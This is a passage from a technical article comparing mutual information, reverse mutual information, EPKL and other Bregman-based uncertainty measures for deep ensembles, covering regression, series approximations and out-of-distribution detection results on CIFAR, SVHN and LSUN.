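| Zero-one | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 |
| Spherical | 0.177 | 0.135 | 0.312 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.073 | 3.760 | 4.833 |

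The reverse zero-one measure is zero because it is calculated with outcomes that follow the average prediction, which is an even split, so every guess is wrong half the time.

The spherical score is strictly proper and compares the directions of the two probability vectors. Its divergence is ‖p‖(1 − cos θ), where ‖p‖ is the length of p and θ is the angle between p and q. A confident distribution is a longer vector than an even one, so the asymmetry is in the opposite direction here and the reverse measure is smaller.

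The Itakura–Saito distance, which engineers use to compare the frequency spectra of signals, comes from G(p) = −Σ log p(y). It is more sensitive to small probabilities than the KL divergence. Its Bregman information is infinite if one model rules out a class that another allows, so not every Bregman information has an upper limit like MI's. Kotelevskii and Panov did not train networks with the corresponding loss because it was unstable.

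### Regression

The construction does not require a finite list of classes. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) shows that a differentiable scoring rule, including one for continuous outcomes, is strictly proper exactly when its extra expected loss is a Bregman divergence between distributions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the approach to generative models, using scores that need only samples from a model, not its probabilities.

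Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, work out the case in which each of M models predicts a number by giving a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The average prediction is then a mixture of M Gaussians. Under log loss, neither the entropy of this mixture nor its KL divergence to or from a single model has a closed form, so MI and RMI require numerical approximation. EPKL compares only pairs of Gaussians and does have a closed form:

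EPKL = (1 / 2M²) × Σ over i, j of [(σ_j² + (μ_i − μ_j)²) / σ_i² − 1]

The three measures take about the same effort to compute in classification, but in regression EPKL is much easier to compute than the other two. Because EPKL divides by each model's predicted variance σ_i², one model with a very small variance can dominate the score, much as a near-zero probability can in classification.

A common shortcut replaces the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance, σ*², and approximates MI as ½ [log σ*² − mean of log σ_i²]. This approximation exceeds MI by the KL divergence from the mixture to the Gaussian, and the error can be large. Suppose two models both have a standard deviation of 1 but predict means of 0 and 20. MI is 0.693, the maximum for two models, while the shortcut gives 2.31 and EPKL is 100.

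Fishkov and colleagues also use three scoring rules with symmetric divergences, for which the pairwise measure is again exactly twice the Bregman information. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for predicting whether the outcome is below t, over every threshold t. The quadratic score is a version of the Brier score for probability densities. The third rule is the squared error of the predicted mean. All three have closed forms for Gaussian mixtures.

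Under squared error, Bregman information is the variance of the models' means, and the expected entropy is the mean of their variances. Like the zero-one score, squared error is proper but not strictly proper. It scores only the mean of a forecast, so its epistemic term is zero when the models predict the same mean, even if their variances differ.

Entropy also becomes harder to interpret, because it depends on the unit of measurement.

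| Scoring rule | Entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ | Effect of switching from metres to centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | ½ log(2πeσ²) | Rises by 4.605 |
| CRPS | σ/√π | Multiplied by 100 |
| Squared error | σ² | Multiplied by 10,000 |
| Quadratic | −1/(2√π σ) | Divided by 100 |

MI, RMI and EPKL do not depend on the unit of the predicted quantity, because they are computed from ratios of densities. The entropy under log loss depends on the unit and is negative for small σ, so the epistemic share of total uncertainty has no fixed meaning in regression. For a single predicted quantity, changing the unit does not affect how any of these measures ranks inputs. If scores for quantities in different units, such as a distance and a time, are added together, changing a unit can affect the ranking under any rule except log loss.

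All four entropies increase with σ, so they rank single Gaussians in the same order. Fishkov and colleagues therefore found perfect rank correlation between the rules' aleatoric measures when they replaced each mixture with one Gaussian. Only the epistemic measures differed substantially between rules.

These differences had little effect on OOD detection. Fishkov and colleagues trained ensembles to read the number formed by four handwritten digits and tested them on other kinds of images. The pairwise measure had an average AUROC of 82.7% under log loss, 82.5% under CRPS, 82.0% under squared error and 81.6% under the quadratic score, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.6 points. Expected entropy reached about 71% under every rule.

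The choice of scoring rule mattered more for rejecting inaccurate predictions, which Fishkov and colleagues measured with a ratio that is lower for better rejection. The pairwise measure had a ratio of 0.325 under squared error, 0.339 under CRPS, 0.397 under log loss and 0.514 under the quadratic score. Total uncertainty, computed as expected entropy plus the pairwise measure, had a ratio of about 0.32 under all four rules.

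## Why the measures can order the same inputs differently

MI, RMI and EPKL all respond to disagreement between the sampled models, but they can rank two inputs in opposite orders. This rarely happens when the disagreement is slight. It happens more easily when one model's prediction is far from the others, and most easily when a model gives almost no probability to a class that has non-negligible probability under another model.

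### Slight disagreement

For a class y, let r be a model's relative deviation from the average:

r = [p_w(y) − p̄(y)] / p̄(y)

If the average is 20% and a model gives 25%, r is 0.25. The model's probability is p̄(y) × (1 + r), and substituting this into the definitions gives

MI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [(1 + r) log(1 + r)]

RMI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [−log(1 + r)]

where each mean is over the models. Now replace log(1 + r) with its series, r − r²/2 + r³/3 − r⁴/4 + …. The terms in r disappear because the deviations average to zero, leaving

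MI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [r²/2 − r³/6 + r⁴/12 − …]

RMI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [r²/2 − r³/3 + r⁴/4 − …]

The first terms are identical. Since the mean of r² is Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y)², both measures start with the approximation given earlier,

½ Σ Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y)

and EPKL, their sum, starts with twice that. When every r is small, the later terms hardly matter. If two models give "cat" 45% and 55%, r is 0.1 in size for both classes, and the r⁴ term raises RMI by only 0.5%. On such inputs the three measures give nearly the same order. This fits the finding by Schweighofer and colleagues that the three rankings are closer on in-distribution images than on OOD ones.

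*Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) describes the same agreement for the f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. Each member averages a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. Near a given distribution, every sufficiently smooth member is proportional to the same squared distance, called chi-square, and swapping its arguments makes almost no difference.

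The Brier divergence does not belong to this family because it does not divide by p̄(y), so it can disagree with MI even when the models are close. Suppose two models give "cat" 40% and 60% on one photograph, and 89% and 99% on another. From the first photograph to the second, MI rises from 0.020 to 0.026, while the Brier divergence falls from 0.020 to 0.005. Smith and Gal used a series to explain why the variance of the class probabilities had worked well in earlier studies of manipulated images. Their leading term is the variance without the division, so it orders inputs as MI does only when the inputs' average class probabilities are similar.

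The series converges only if no model gives a class more than twice its average probability, and even then it can converge slowly. *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (Nielsen and Nock, 2013) tests it on two Poisson distributions with means of 0.6 and 0.3, whose KL divergence is 0.1158. The first term gives 0.0809, the first three terms sum to 0.1017, and the first fourteen sum to 0.1150.

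For continuous outcomes, the series can be useless. Nielsen and Hadjeres (2019), in *On power chi expansions of f-divergences*, give the values needed to compute it for two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart. The KL divergence between them is 0.5, but the first three terms of the series are 0.86, −4.64 and 84.1.

### When one model stands apart

The next term separates MI from RMI. Write M₃(y) for the mean of [p_w(y) − p̄(y)]³, which is positive when a few models lie far above the average and the rest lie slightly below it. Then

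MI ≈ ½ Σ Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y) − (1/6) Σ M₃(y) / p̄(y)²

RMI ≈ ½ Σ Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y) − (1/3) Σ M₃(y) / p̄(y)²

and the difference is

MI − RMI ≈ (1/6) Σ M₃(y) / p̄(y)²

Because the term divides by p̄(y)², the least probable classes have most of the influence on it. The term makes MI larger than RMI when one model gives an unlikely class much more probability than the others do, and RMI larger than MI when one model gives it much less.

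The table shows three photographs on which five models give "dog" an average of 10%. The last three columns are exact values, not approximations.

| Probabilities of "dog" | First term of MI and RMI | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models 8%, one 18% | 0.0089 | 0.0078 | 0.0070 | 0.0148 |
| Four models 12%, one 2% | 0.0089 | 0.0119 | 0.0185 | 0.0304 |
| Four models 7%, one 22% | 0.0200 | 0.0168 | 0.0149 | 0.0317 |

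The first two photographs have the same average and the same variance, so the first term is the same for both, yet RMI is 2.6 times as large on the second. MI and EPKL are higher on the third photograph than on the second, while RMI is lower. None of the predicted probabilities is extreme, and every model classifies the animal as a cat.

*Not Just How Much, But Where*, which approximates MI by its first term, uses the next term as a warning. For each class it computes a skewness ratio that compares the two:

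ratio = |M₃(y)| / [3 × p̄(y) × Var[p_w(y)]]

For "dog" the ratio is 0.2 in the first two rows and 0.3 in the third. A ratio far below 1 means the third-order term is negligible for that class. The paper leaves this term out of the approximation because extra terms improve accuracy only when the models are close together, and the case that matters is high uncertainty.

In two situations, all the odd terms cancel. One arises with two classes when the average is an even split, as Nielsen and Hadjeres point out. The other arises with two equally weighted models, since one is always as far above the average as the other is below it. What remains is

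MI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [r²/2 + r⁴/12 + r⁶/30 + …]

RMI = Σ p̄(y) × mean of [r²/2 + r⁴/4 + r⁶/6 + …]

Every term after the first is larger for RMI, so RMI is never below MI in these situations. The pigeon, whose average is 50%, is an example.

### Three inputs and several orders

Suppose two equally weighted models classify three photographs. On photograph A, one model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. On B, one gives 50% and the other gives one in a million. On C, both give 50%. The first six rows of the table are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each of the other rows uses the scale of its scoring rule.

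| Measure | A: 90% and 10% | B: 50% and one in a million | C: 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.368 | 0.216 | 0 |
| RMI | 0.511 | 1.511 | 0 |
| EPKL | 0.879 | 1.727 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.325 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Expected pairwise cross-entropy | 1.204 | 2.074 | 0.693 |
| Brier: Bregman information and its reverse | 0.320 | 0.125 | 0 |
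| Brier: pairwise | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Zero-one: Bregman information | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-one: reverse | 0 | 0 or 0.250 | 0 |
| Zero-one: pairwise | 0.400 | 0 or 0.250 | 0 |

MI ranks A first, while RMI and EPKL rank B first. MI measures how much we would learn, on average, about which model is right by seeing the label, and we would learn more on A. On A, either label would raise one model's probability of being right from 50% to 90%. On B, the label "cat" would make the first model almost certain to be right, but it has only a 25% chance of occurring. The more likely label, "dog", would raise the second model's probability only from 50% to about 67%.

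RMI is the extra log loss from forecasting with a randomly chosen model when outcomes follow the models' average prediction. On B, "cat" occurs a quarter of the time under that average, and the second model loses 13.8 nats each time. The second model also accounts for B's high EPKL. Of the four ordered pairs of models, 90% of the total comes from the pair where outcomes follow the first model and the second makes the forecast.

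Both orders are valid. If either model could be the true one, predicting with their average has a larger expected avoidable loss on A than on B, while predicting with one of them chosen at random has a larger expected avoidable loss on B.

The Brier measures rank A first, as MI does. Under the zero-one score, B's value depends on how the software breaks the first model's tie between "cat" and "dog". The pairwise measure is 0 if the tie goes to "dog", because both models then have the same top class, and 0.250 if it goes to "cat".

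Every divergence measure, whatever its scoring rule, gives C a score of zero because all the models assign equal probability to cat and dog. Expected entropy ranks the inputs in the reverse order of MI, with C first and A last. The entropy of the average prediction is the same for A and C.

C could be a dark photograph of a cat, which should score low on a measure of epistemic uncertainty, or a pigeon with no features that any of the networks recognises. The predictions are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the class probabilities can distinguish them. An OOD input to which both models assign a 99% probability of "cat" would be even harder to detect, because its entropy would also be low.

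These differences also affect AUROC. In the table below, one of the three photographs is the OOD input and the other two are in-distribution.

| OOD photograph | MI | RMI and EPKL | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Whether a measure succeeds on a test can therefore depend on which of these patterns the unfamiliar images produce. Real datasets contain a mix of patterns, in both the OOD and the in-distribution images, so we cannot tell from the formulas alone which measure will do best.

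### How near-zero probabilities decide the order

B's position under RMI and EPKL depends on the second model's very small probability of "cat". The next table varies that probability while the first model's stays at 50%.

| Second model's probability of "cat" | MI | RMI | EPKL | Brier Bregman information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.563 | 0.120 |
| One in a thousand | 0.212 | 0.649 | 0.862 | 0.125 |
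| One in a million | 0.216 | 1.511 | 1.727 | 0.125 |
| One in a billion | 0.216 | 2.375 | 2.590 | 0.125 |
| One in a trillion | 0.216 | 3.238 | 3.454 | 0.125 |

If ε is the second model's probability, then for small ε

EPKL ≈ ⅛ log(1/ε)

RMI ≈ ⅛ log(1/ε) − 0.216

so each further factor of ten adds 0.288 to both, without end. MI and the Brier measure have stopped changing by then. B's RMI overtakes A's when ε falls below about 0.3%, but its EPKL overtakes A's only below about 0.09%. Between those values, RMI and EPKL disagree about which photograph ranks first.

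A larger ensemble weakens the effect but does not remove it. Once one of N models gives class y a tiny probability, dividing that probability by ten adds about 2.303 × p̄(y)/N to RMI and EPKL, where p̄(y) is the average probability the models give the class. If nine models give "cat" 50% and a tenth gives it almost nothing, each further tenfold drop in the tenth model's probability adds about 0.104. When all the models nearly rule out a class, p̄(y) is tiny too, so the class adds little to either measure.

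Training hardly determines whether a network gives an unlikely class a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. For a photograph of a dog, lowering the probability of "cat" from one in a million to one in a billion improves the log loss by only about a millionth of a nat. Checking such probabilities by counting how often they fail would take millions of labelled photographs, and the CIFAR10 test set has only 10,000. Their size depends largely on how the network extends its raw scores beyond the range that the data constrain. It may still help to detect OOD inputs if the scores change in a regular way as inputs become less familiar, but the definition of RMI doesn't guarantee this.

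#### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Each model's top class stays the same, so its accuracy does too, but the order in which a measure ranks the inputs by uncertainty may change.

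Applying a temperature of 2 to both models changes their probabilities of "cat" to 75% and 25% on A, and to 50% and about 0.1% on B. MI falls from 0.368 to 0.131 on A but only from 0.216 to 0.212 on B, because the second model's probability of "cat" on B was so extreme that it stays close to zero. MI now ranks B first, as RMI and EPKL already did. Its ranking switches at a temperature just under 1.5.

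Greater confidence can also reverse RMI's order. On a photograph to which the models give "cat" probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, RMI is 0.649, compared with 0.511 on A. If the networks' raw scores were four times as large, RMI would be 3.24 on that photograph and 3.70 on A, so A would rank first. This happens because both models become more extreme on A, while the undecided model stays at 50% on the other photograph. Two ensembles with the same top classes on every image can therefore get different AUROCs from the same measure only because one was trained to be more confident.

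The temperature that Malinin and Gales use for translation changes how much weight each candidate sentence receives in the estimate, but it does not change the models' own probabilities.

#### Numerical clipping

Software that replaces very small probabilities with a fixed floor can also change the order. Suppose two models give "cat" 99.9% and 0.1% on one photograph, while on a second photograph one model gives "cat" 50% and the other's probability has been rounded to zero.

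| Floor | RMI on the first photograph | RMI on the second photograph | Higher RMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.761 | 1.511 | First |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.761 | 2.662 | First |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.761 | 3.238 | Second |

Lowering the floor from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² also reverses the order of the two photographs under EPKL. EPKL is 3.446 on the first photograph, and on the second it rises from 2.878 to 3.454. To three decimals, MI is 0.685 on the first and 0.216 on the second with any of these floors.

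A high floor also hides differences between very small probabilities. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, a model that gives "cat" a probability of one in a million and a model that gives it one in a trillion contribute the same amount. This limits the influence of a single extreme model, but two papers that use different floors may report different measures under the same name.

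## Out-of-distribution tests on images

Two groups used deep ensembles to test which measure best detects unfamiliar images. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer and colleagues compared the measures on 16 pairs of datasets and on increasingly damaged images. Kotelevskii and Panov compared them on blurred images and on images of unfamiliar things. Plain entropy usually beat the divergence measures on images of unfamiliar things, but the divergence measures did better on moderately damaged images of familiar things.

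### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s, a common and fairly small type of image classifier, on each of four datasets: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (similar photographs sorted into 100 classes), SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match the others). They tested how well each ensemble distinguished its own dataset's test images from those of the other three datasets and from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. This gives 16 pairs of an in-distribution and an OOD dataset. The results cover five runs.

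Averaged over the 16 pairs, the entropy of the average and the expected pairwise cross-entropy had the highest AUROCs. Measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty did better as a group than the divergence measures, which include MI, RMI and EPKL. The ranking was the same under two other common metrics of detection performance. These results contradict the widespread assumption that OOD detection calls for a measure of epistemic uncertainty because models lack knowledge about unfamiliar inputs.

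An epistemic measure performed best on only one of the 16 pairs, Tiny-ImageNet against SVHN. This is weak evidence for epistemic measures, because eight were tested and one could easily come first on some pair by chance. But the 15 to 1 count is also weaker evidence for entropy than it appears. The 16 pairs share four training sets, and for three of these the choice of OOD dataset made little difference to the results, so the experiment is closer to four independent comparisons than to sixteen.

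With two other architectures, DenseNet-169 and RegNet-Y 800MF, the general pattern was the same, but expected entropy had the highest average AUROC. Expected entropy ignores disagreement between the models, so an ensemble that uses it to detect unfamiliar images benefits only from averaging out its members' peculiarities.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the aleatoric measures may have done well because these datasets contain little noise. If nearly every in-distribution image has one clear label, the networks' predictions for these images rarely have high entropy, so high entropy is a sign that an image is OOD. In a dataset full of ambiguous images, many in-distribution images would also have high entropy and be mistaken for OOD images. One could test this explanation by training on deliberately mislabelled images and repeating the OOD tests. Kotelevskii and Panov made versions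 of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with some labels swapped, but used them to study how well the measures detect errors, not OOD images.

### Images with increasing damage

Schweighofer and colleagues consider the 16 pairs comparatively strong shifts. To study milder ones, they used CIFAR10-C, which contains copies of the CIFAR10 test images with 15 main kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They tested how well an ensemble trained on ordinary CIFAR10 images could distinguish the damaged copies from the clean originals.

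The epistemic measures detected the damage better than the measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty at intermediate severities, but all three groups did about equally well at the highest severity. These results are averages over the 15 kinds of damage, so a measure could do well on fog and badly on noise.

Damaging an image does not change its correct label, even at the most severe level. Entropy performs worse than the divergence measures at lower levels of damage and only matches them at the most severe level, although it outperforms them on the pairs of datasets. Its advantage on those pairs therefore seems to depend on more than how far the images are from the training data.

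### Blurred images and unfamiliar things

Kotelevskii and Panov tested this difference more directly. They trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100, using the ResNet-18 and VGG19 architectures. The OOD images came from SVHN, the CIFAR dataset the ensemble was not trained on, and blurred copies of both CIFAR datasets. The blur was mild, with a filter three pixels wide and a strength between 0.1 and 2.0 pixels. The lowest strengths hardly change an image, so if the strength was random for each image, as it is in common image libraries when given a range, some of the blurred images would be practically impossible to detect as OOD.

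They expected divergence measures to do well on all these datasets and aleatoric measures to do badly. They were right about blurred images of the training classes. For the CIFAR100 ensembles, the divergence measures detected blurred CIFAR100 images with an average AUROC of 77.55%, compared with 71.40% for the aleatoric measures. On SVHN, the aleatoric measures did better, with 84.90% compared with 73.99% for the divergence measures.

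The aleatoric figures here average two measures, expected entropy and the entropy of the average, although the second usually counts as total uncertainty. Kotelevskii and Panov list the measures separately in their appendix, and the table below orders four of them by the weight they give to disagreement. Expected entropy doesn't include disagreement. The entropy of the average adds Bregman information, a measure of disagreement, to expected entropy, and the expected pairwise loss adds the larger pairwise divergence instead. The last column is the pairwise divergence alone. Under log loss, the last two measures are the expected pairwise cross-entropy and EPKL. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

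| Training set | OOD images | Expected entropy | Entropy of the average | Expected pairwise loss | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Blurred CIFAR10 | 83.26 | 85.49 | 86.30 | 87.84 |
| CIFAR10 | Blurred CIFAR100 | 93.75 | 95.22 | 95.62 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 91.11 | 90.99 | 90.75 | 90.07 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 94.55 | 94.54 | 94.34 | 93.31 |
| CIFAR100 | Blurred CIFAR100 | 70.18 | 72.62 | 75.68 | 77.87 |
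| CIFAR100 | Blurred CIFAR10 | 86.74 | 89.18 | 91.45 | 85.76 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 79.25 | 79.44 | 79.10 | 72.78 |
| CIFAR100 | SVHN | 84.95 | 84.85 | 84.33 | 74.11 |

Each figure pools results from ensembles trained with different scoring rules, and each ensemble's uncertainty is measured with the rule used to train it. The figures come from the 2024 version of this work, which Kotelevskii and colleagues revised in 2025. They have no error bars, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

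Each increase in the weight on disagreement raises the AUROC for blurred images of the training classes and lowers it for SVHN's images of house numbers. At least for the CIFAR100 ensembles, the fall on SVHN is slight while the measure still includes expected entropy, but large at the last step, where only the divergence remains.

#### Unfamiliar classes or poor image quality?

Kotelevskii and Panov attribute the pattern to whether the image belongs to one of the training classes and so has a correct label. But two rows of their results suggest that image quality also matters. Blurred CIFAR100 images belong to classes that a CIFAR10 ensemble was not trained on, yet the divergence measures did slightly better on them than the aleatoric ones.

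Comparing sharp and blurred copies of the same unfamiliar images isolates the effect of blur. The table shows how many points higher the divergence measures scored on average than the aleatoric measures. A negative number means they scored lower.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | −0.97 | +1.17 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | −6.65 | −2.60 |

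Blurring shifts the comparison in favour of the divergence measures by 2.1 points in one case and 4.1 in the other. The classes are just as unfamiliar as before, so the absence of a correct label can't be the whole explanation. For the CIFAR10 ensembles, blurred CIFAR100 images were the easiest of the four sets to detect and blurred CIFAR10 images the hardest. The divergence measures did better on both, so the result doesn't depend simply on how easy the images are to detect.

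The training set also makes a large difference. On SVHN, the aleatoric measures led by 1.2 points for the CIFAR10 ensembles and by 10.9 points for the CIFAR100 ensembles. One possible reason is that CIFAR100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR10. Networks trained on less data per class will disagree more about ordinary test images, and disagreement is then a weaker sign that an image is unfamiliar. Low noise probably does not fully explain entropy's success, because entropy's lead is larger for CIFAR100, even though the networks are less sure of familiar images there than for CIFAR10.

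### MI, RMI and EPKL compared with one another

The appendix to Kotelevskii and Panov also gives separate results for the three kinds of divergence measure. These results too pool several scoring rules, so they apply to the general measures and not specifically to MI, RMI and EPKL, which are the log-loss versions.

| Training set | OOD images | Bregman information (MI type) | Reverse Bregman information (RMI type) | Pairwise divergence (EPKL type) |
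|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Blurred CIFAR10 | 87.63 | 87.93 | 87.84 |
| CIFAR10 | Blurred CIFAR100 | 95.60 | 95.68 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 90.20 | 89.96 | 90.07 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 93.39 | 93.23 | 93.31 |
| CIFAR100 | Blurred CIFAR100 | 76.76 | 78.03 | 77.87 |
| CIFAR100 | Blurred CIFAR10 | 85.83 | 84.48 | 85.76 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 73.49 | 71.82 | 72.78 |
| CIFAR100 | SVHN | 75.07 | 72.80 | 74.11 |

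Kotelevskii and Panov conclude that none of the three measures is consistently best. However, the reverse measure, which reacts most strongly to confident disagreement, ranks first on exactly the three pairs where disagreement is the better signal, meaning that the divergence measures as a group beat the aleatoric ones. On the other five pairs, Bregman information ranks first and the reverse measure last. The pairwise divergence, which is the sum of the two, is always in between. This pattern is tentative and should be checked elsewhere, because the eight pairs overlap and the gaps for the CIFAR10 ensembles are 0.3 points or less.

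Pooling results across scoring rules understates the differences between the three measures. Kotelevskii and Panov trained networks with log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. Under the Brier score, the three measures always rank images identically, so those ensembles contribute a difference of zero. For the CIFAR100 ensembles on SVHN, the pooled gap between Bregman information and its reverse is 2.27 points. If the three rules have equal weight in the average, the gap must average about 3.4 points under the other two. The pooled figures do not separate log loss from the spherical score, so the gap between MI and RMI cannot be calculated from them.

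These gaps are much smaller than the gap between entropy and divergence measures. For the CIFAR100 ensembles on SVHN, switching from the reverse measure to Bregman information adds about 2 points, while switching to expected entropy adds 12.

#### Training with one loss and measuring with another

Kotelevskii and Panov also computed the measures with scoring rules other than the one used in training, for example Brier measures for an ensemble trained with log loss. The AUROC of the aleatoric measures fell by only about a quarter of a point on average over the eight pairs. That of the divergence measures fell by about 4.5 points. For the CIFAR100 ensembles on SVHN, it fell from 73.99% to 65.46%, and some combinations of training loss and measure did worse than chance.

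This fits how the rules differ. Their entropies all rise as a prediction becomes more even, so they rank individual predictions similarly. But their divergences treat small probabilities very differently, and each training loss produces a different pattern of small probabilities.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mismatched measures, however, because they include zero-one and Itakura–Saito measures, which have no matched counterpart because no network was trained with those losses. The zero-one divergences are zero whenever all the networks predict the same class, and the Itakura–Saito ones are extremely sensitive to small probabilities, so both might do badly whatever the training loss. Kotelevskii and Panov repeated the comparison without the Itakura–Saito measures and still found erratic results, particularly for networks trained with the spherical score. Most classifiers are trained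 with log loss, for which MI, RMI and EPKL are the matching measures.

### How similarly the measures rank images

Schweighofer and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to quantify how closely the measures agree in ranking images. Using ensembles trained on CIFAR10, they computed the correlations separately for the CIFAR10 test images and for LSUN.

On the CIFAR10 images, MI, RMI and EPKL were highly correlated. The measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty fell into two groups, one for a single fixed network and the other for the average or a freshly sampled network, with high correlations within each group. The choice of substitute for the true model made little difference to total uncertainty on these images, as one would expect if the networks mostly agree and the divergence is only a small part of the total.

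On the LSUN images, the correlations were very low overall. MI, RMI and EPKL were still among the most strongly correlated measures, but less so than on CIFAR10.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the correlation among MI, RMI and EPKL to EPKL being the sum of the other two. That explains why EPKL is correlated with each of them, but not why MI and RMI are correlated with each other, since unrelated quantities can also be added together. A better explanation is that MI and RMI have the same leading term when the models nearly agree. This also accounts for the weaker correlation on LSUN, where the networks are more likely to disagree strongly and the later terms matter more.

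The low correlations on LSUN are consistent with the detection results, in which the entropy of the average and the expected pairwise cross-entropy both did very well. AUROC does not depend on the order among OOD images, so two measures could order the LSUN images in unrelated ways and still place nearly all of them above the CIFAR10 images.

AUROC does not capture the order among OOD images, which matters once there is an alarm threshold. If two measures order the LSUN images very differently and each misses 10% of them, they will mostly miss different images. A person who reviews only the highest-scoring images would also see a different selection under each measure.

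The expected pairwise cross-entropy equals the entropy of the average prediction plus RMI. If these two measures of total uncertainty rank the LSUN images differently, RMI must vary enough between images to change the ranking. RMI does not vary that much on the CIFAR10 images, where the two measures agree closely.

### Why mild and strong shifts may favour different measures

One possible explanation for this pattern, based on the formulas, is that disagreement is large only when the models are confident. If an image is so strange that every network spreads its probability over many classes, the networks' predictions become similar again and the divergences shrink, while the entropy keeps rising.

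Suppose two networks classify an image into ten classes and assign the highest probability to different ones. This highest probability is the same for both networks, and each divides the rest equally among the other nine classes.

| Probability of the favourite class | Expected entropy | Entropy of the average | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.545 | 1.116 | 0.572 | 1.382 | 1.953 |
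| 30% | 2.149 | 2.219 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.150 |

The networks disagree about the top class in both rows. When their confidence drops from 90% to 30%, the entropy of the average doubles, but MI falls to an eighth and RMI to about a seventeenth. A familiar image on which the networks disagree somewhat could easily have an MI above 0.070, so MI would miss the second image, which entropy would clearly flag.

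Mild damage may often produce the first kind of response. Each network can still recognise something in the image, but different networks rely on different details and so predict different classes. Images of unfamiliar things may more often produce the second kind, leaving every network uncertain. If so, disagreement would rise with damage and eventually level off or fall. This is compatible with the results on CIFAR10-C, where the epistemic measures no longer outperform the others at the highest severity.

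The account would also explain why RMI, which shrinks more than MI when the networks lose confidence, was the best of the three divergence measures on blurred images of the training classes and the worst on house numbers.

Detection results alone cannot confirm this, because they show which measure separates two sets of images better but not whether its scores rose on one set or fell on the other. A direct test would plot average expected entropy and average MI at each level of damage and for each unfamiliar dataset. If expected entropy keeps rising while MI flattens or falls, the explanation is right. If MI also keeps rising, entropy must separate the images better for some other reason, such as the amount of disagreement on familiar images.

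### Choosing a measure when the kind of shift is unknown

Someone who deploys an OOD detector usually does not know whether the OOD inputs will be blurred photographs or house numbers. Kotelevskii and Panov recommend a measure of total uncertainty in this case. One way to check this advice is to compare each measure with the best of the six on the pair where it trails by the most.

| Measure | Average AUROC over the eight pairs | Largest shortfall from the best measure | Pair with the largest shortfall |
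|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pairwise loss | 87.2 | 2.4 | CIFAR100 against blurred CIFAR100 |
| Entropy of the average | 86.5 | 5.4 | CIFAR100 against blurred CIFAR100 |
| Expected entropy | 85.5 | 7.9 | CIFAR100 against blurred CIFAR100 |
| Bregman information | 84.7 | 9.9 | CIFAR100 against SVHN |
| Pairwise divergence | 84.7 | 10.8 | CIFAR100 against SVHN |
| Reverse Bregman information | 84.2 | 12.2 | CIFAR100 against SVHN |

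The expected pairwise loss, whose log-loss version is the expected pairwise cross-entropy, had the highest average and the smallest worst case. It was the best measure outright on only one of the eight pairs, blurred CIFAR10 images given to a CIFAR100 ensemble, where it reached 91.45%. Its two parts, expected entropy and the pairwise divergence, reached 86.74% and 85.76% on that pair.

A sum can detect OOD images better than either of its parts if each part detects images that the other misses. Suppose one OOD image has an expected entropy of 1.0 and a divergence of 0.1, a second has 0.1 and 1.0, and a familiar image has 0.3 for both. Either part alone ranks only one OOD image above the familiar one, for an AUROC of 50%. The sum is 1.1 for both OOD images and 0.6 for the familiar image, for an AUROC of 100%. A set of blurred images of unfamiliar things could well include both types of OOD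 image.

In these tests, EPKL is therefore more useful when added to expected entropy than as a detector on its own. The results of Schweighofer and colleagues with ResNet-18 also suggest this, since expected pairwise cross-entropy was one of the two best measures and EPKL was not. But expected entropy alone did best with their other two architectures, so adding EPKL does not always help.

All of these experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images and networks that are small by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size for large vision models. The results also apply only to deep ensembles. With dropout or Laplace samples, even the epistemic measures' advantage on moderately damaged images disappears. Hofman and colleagues argue that no single measure is best for every purpose.

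## How the sampling method changes the ranking

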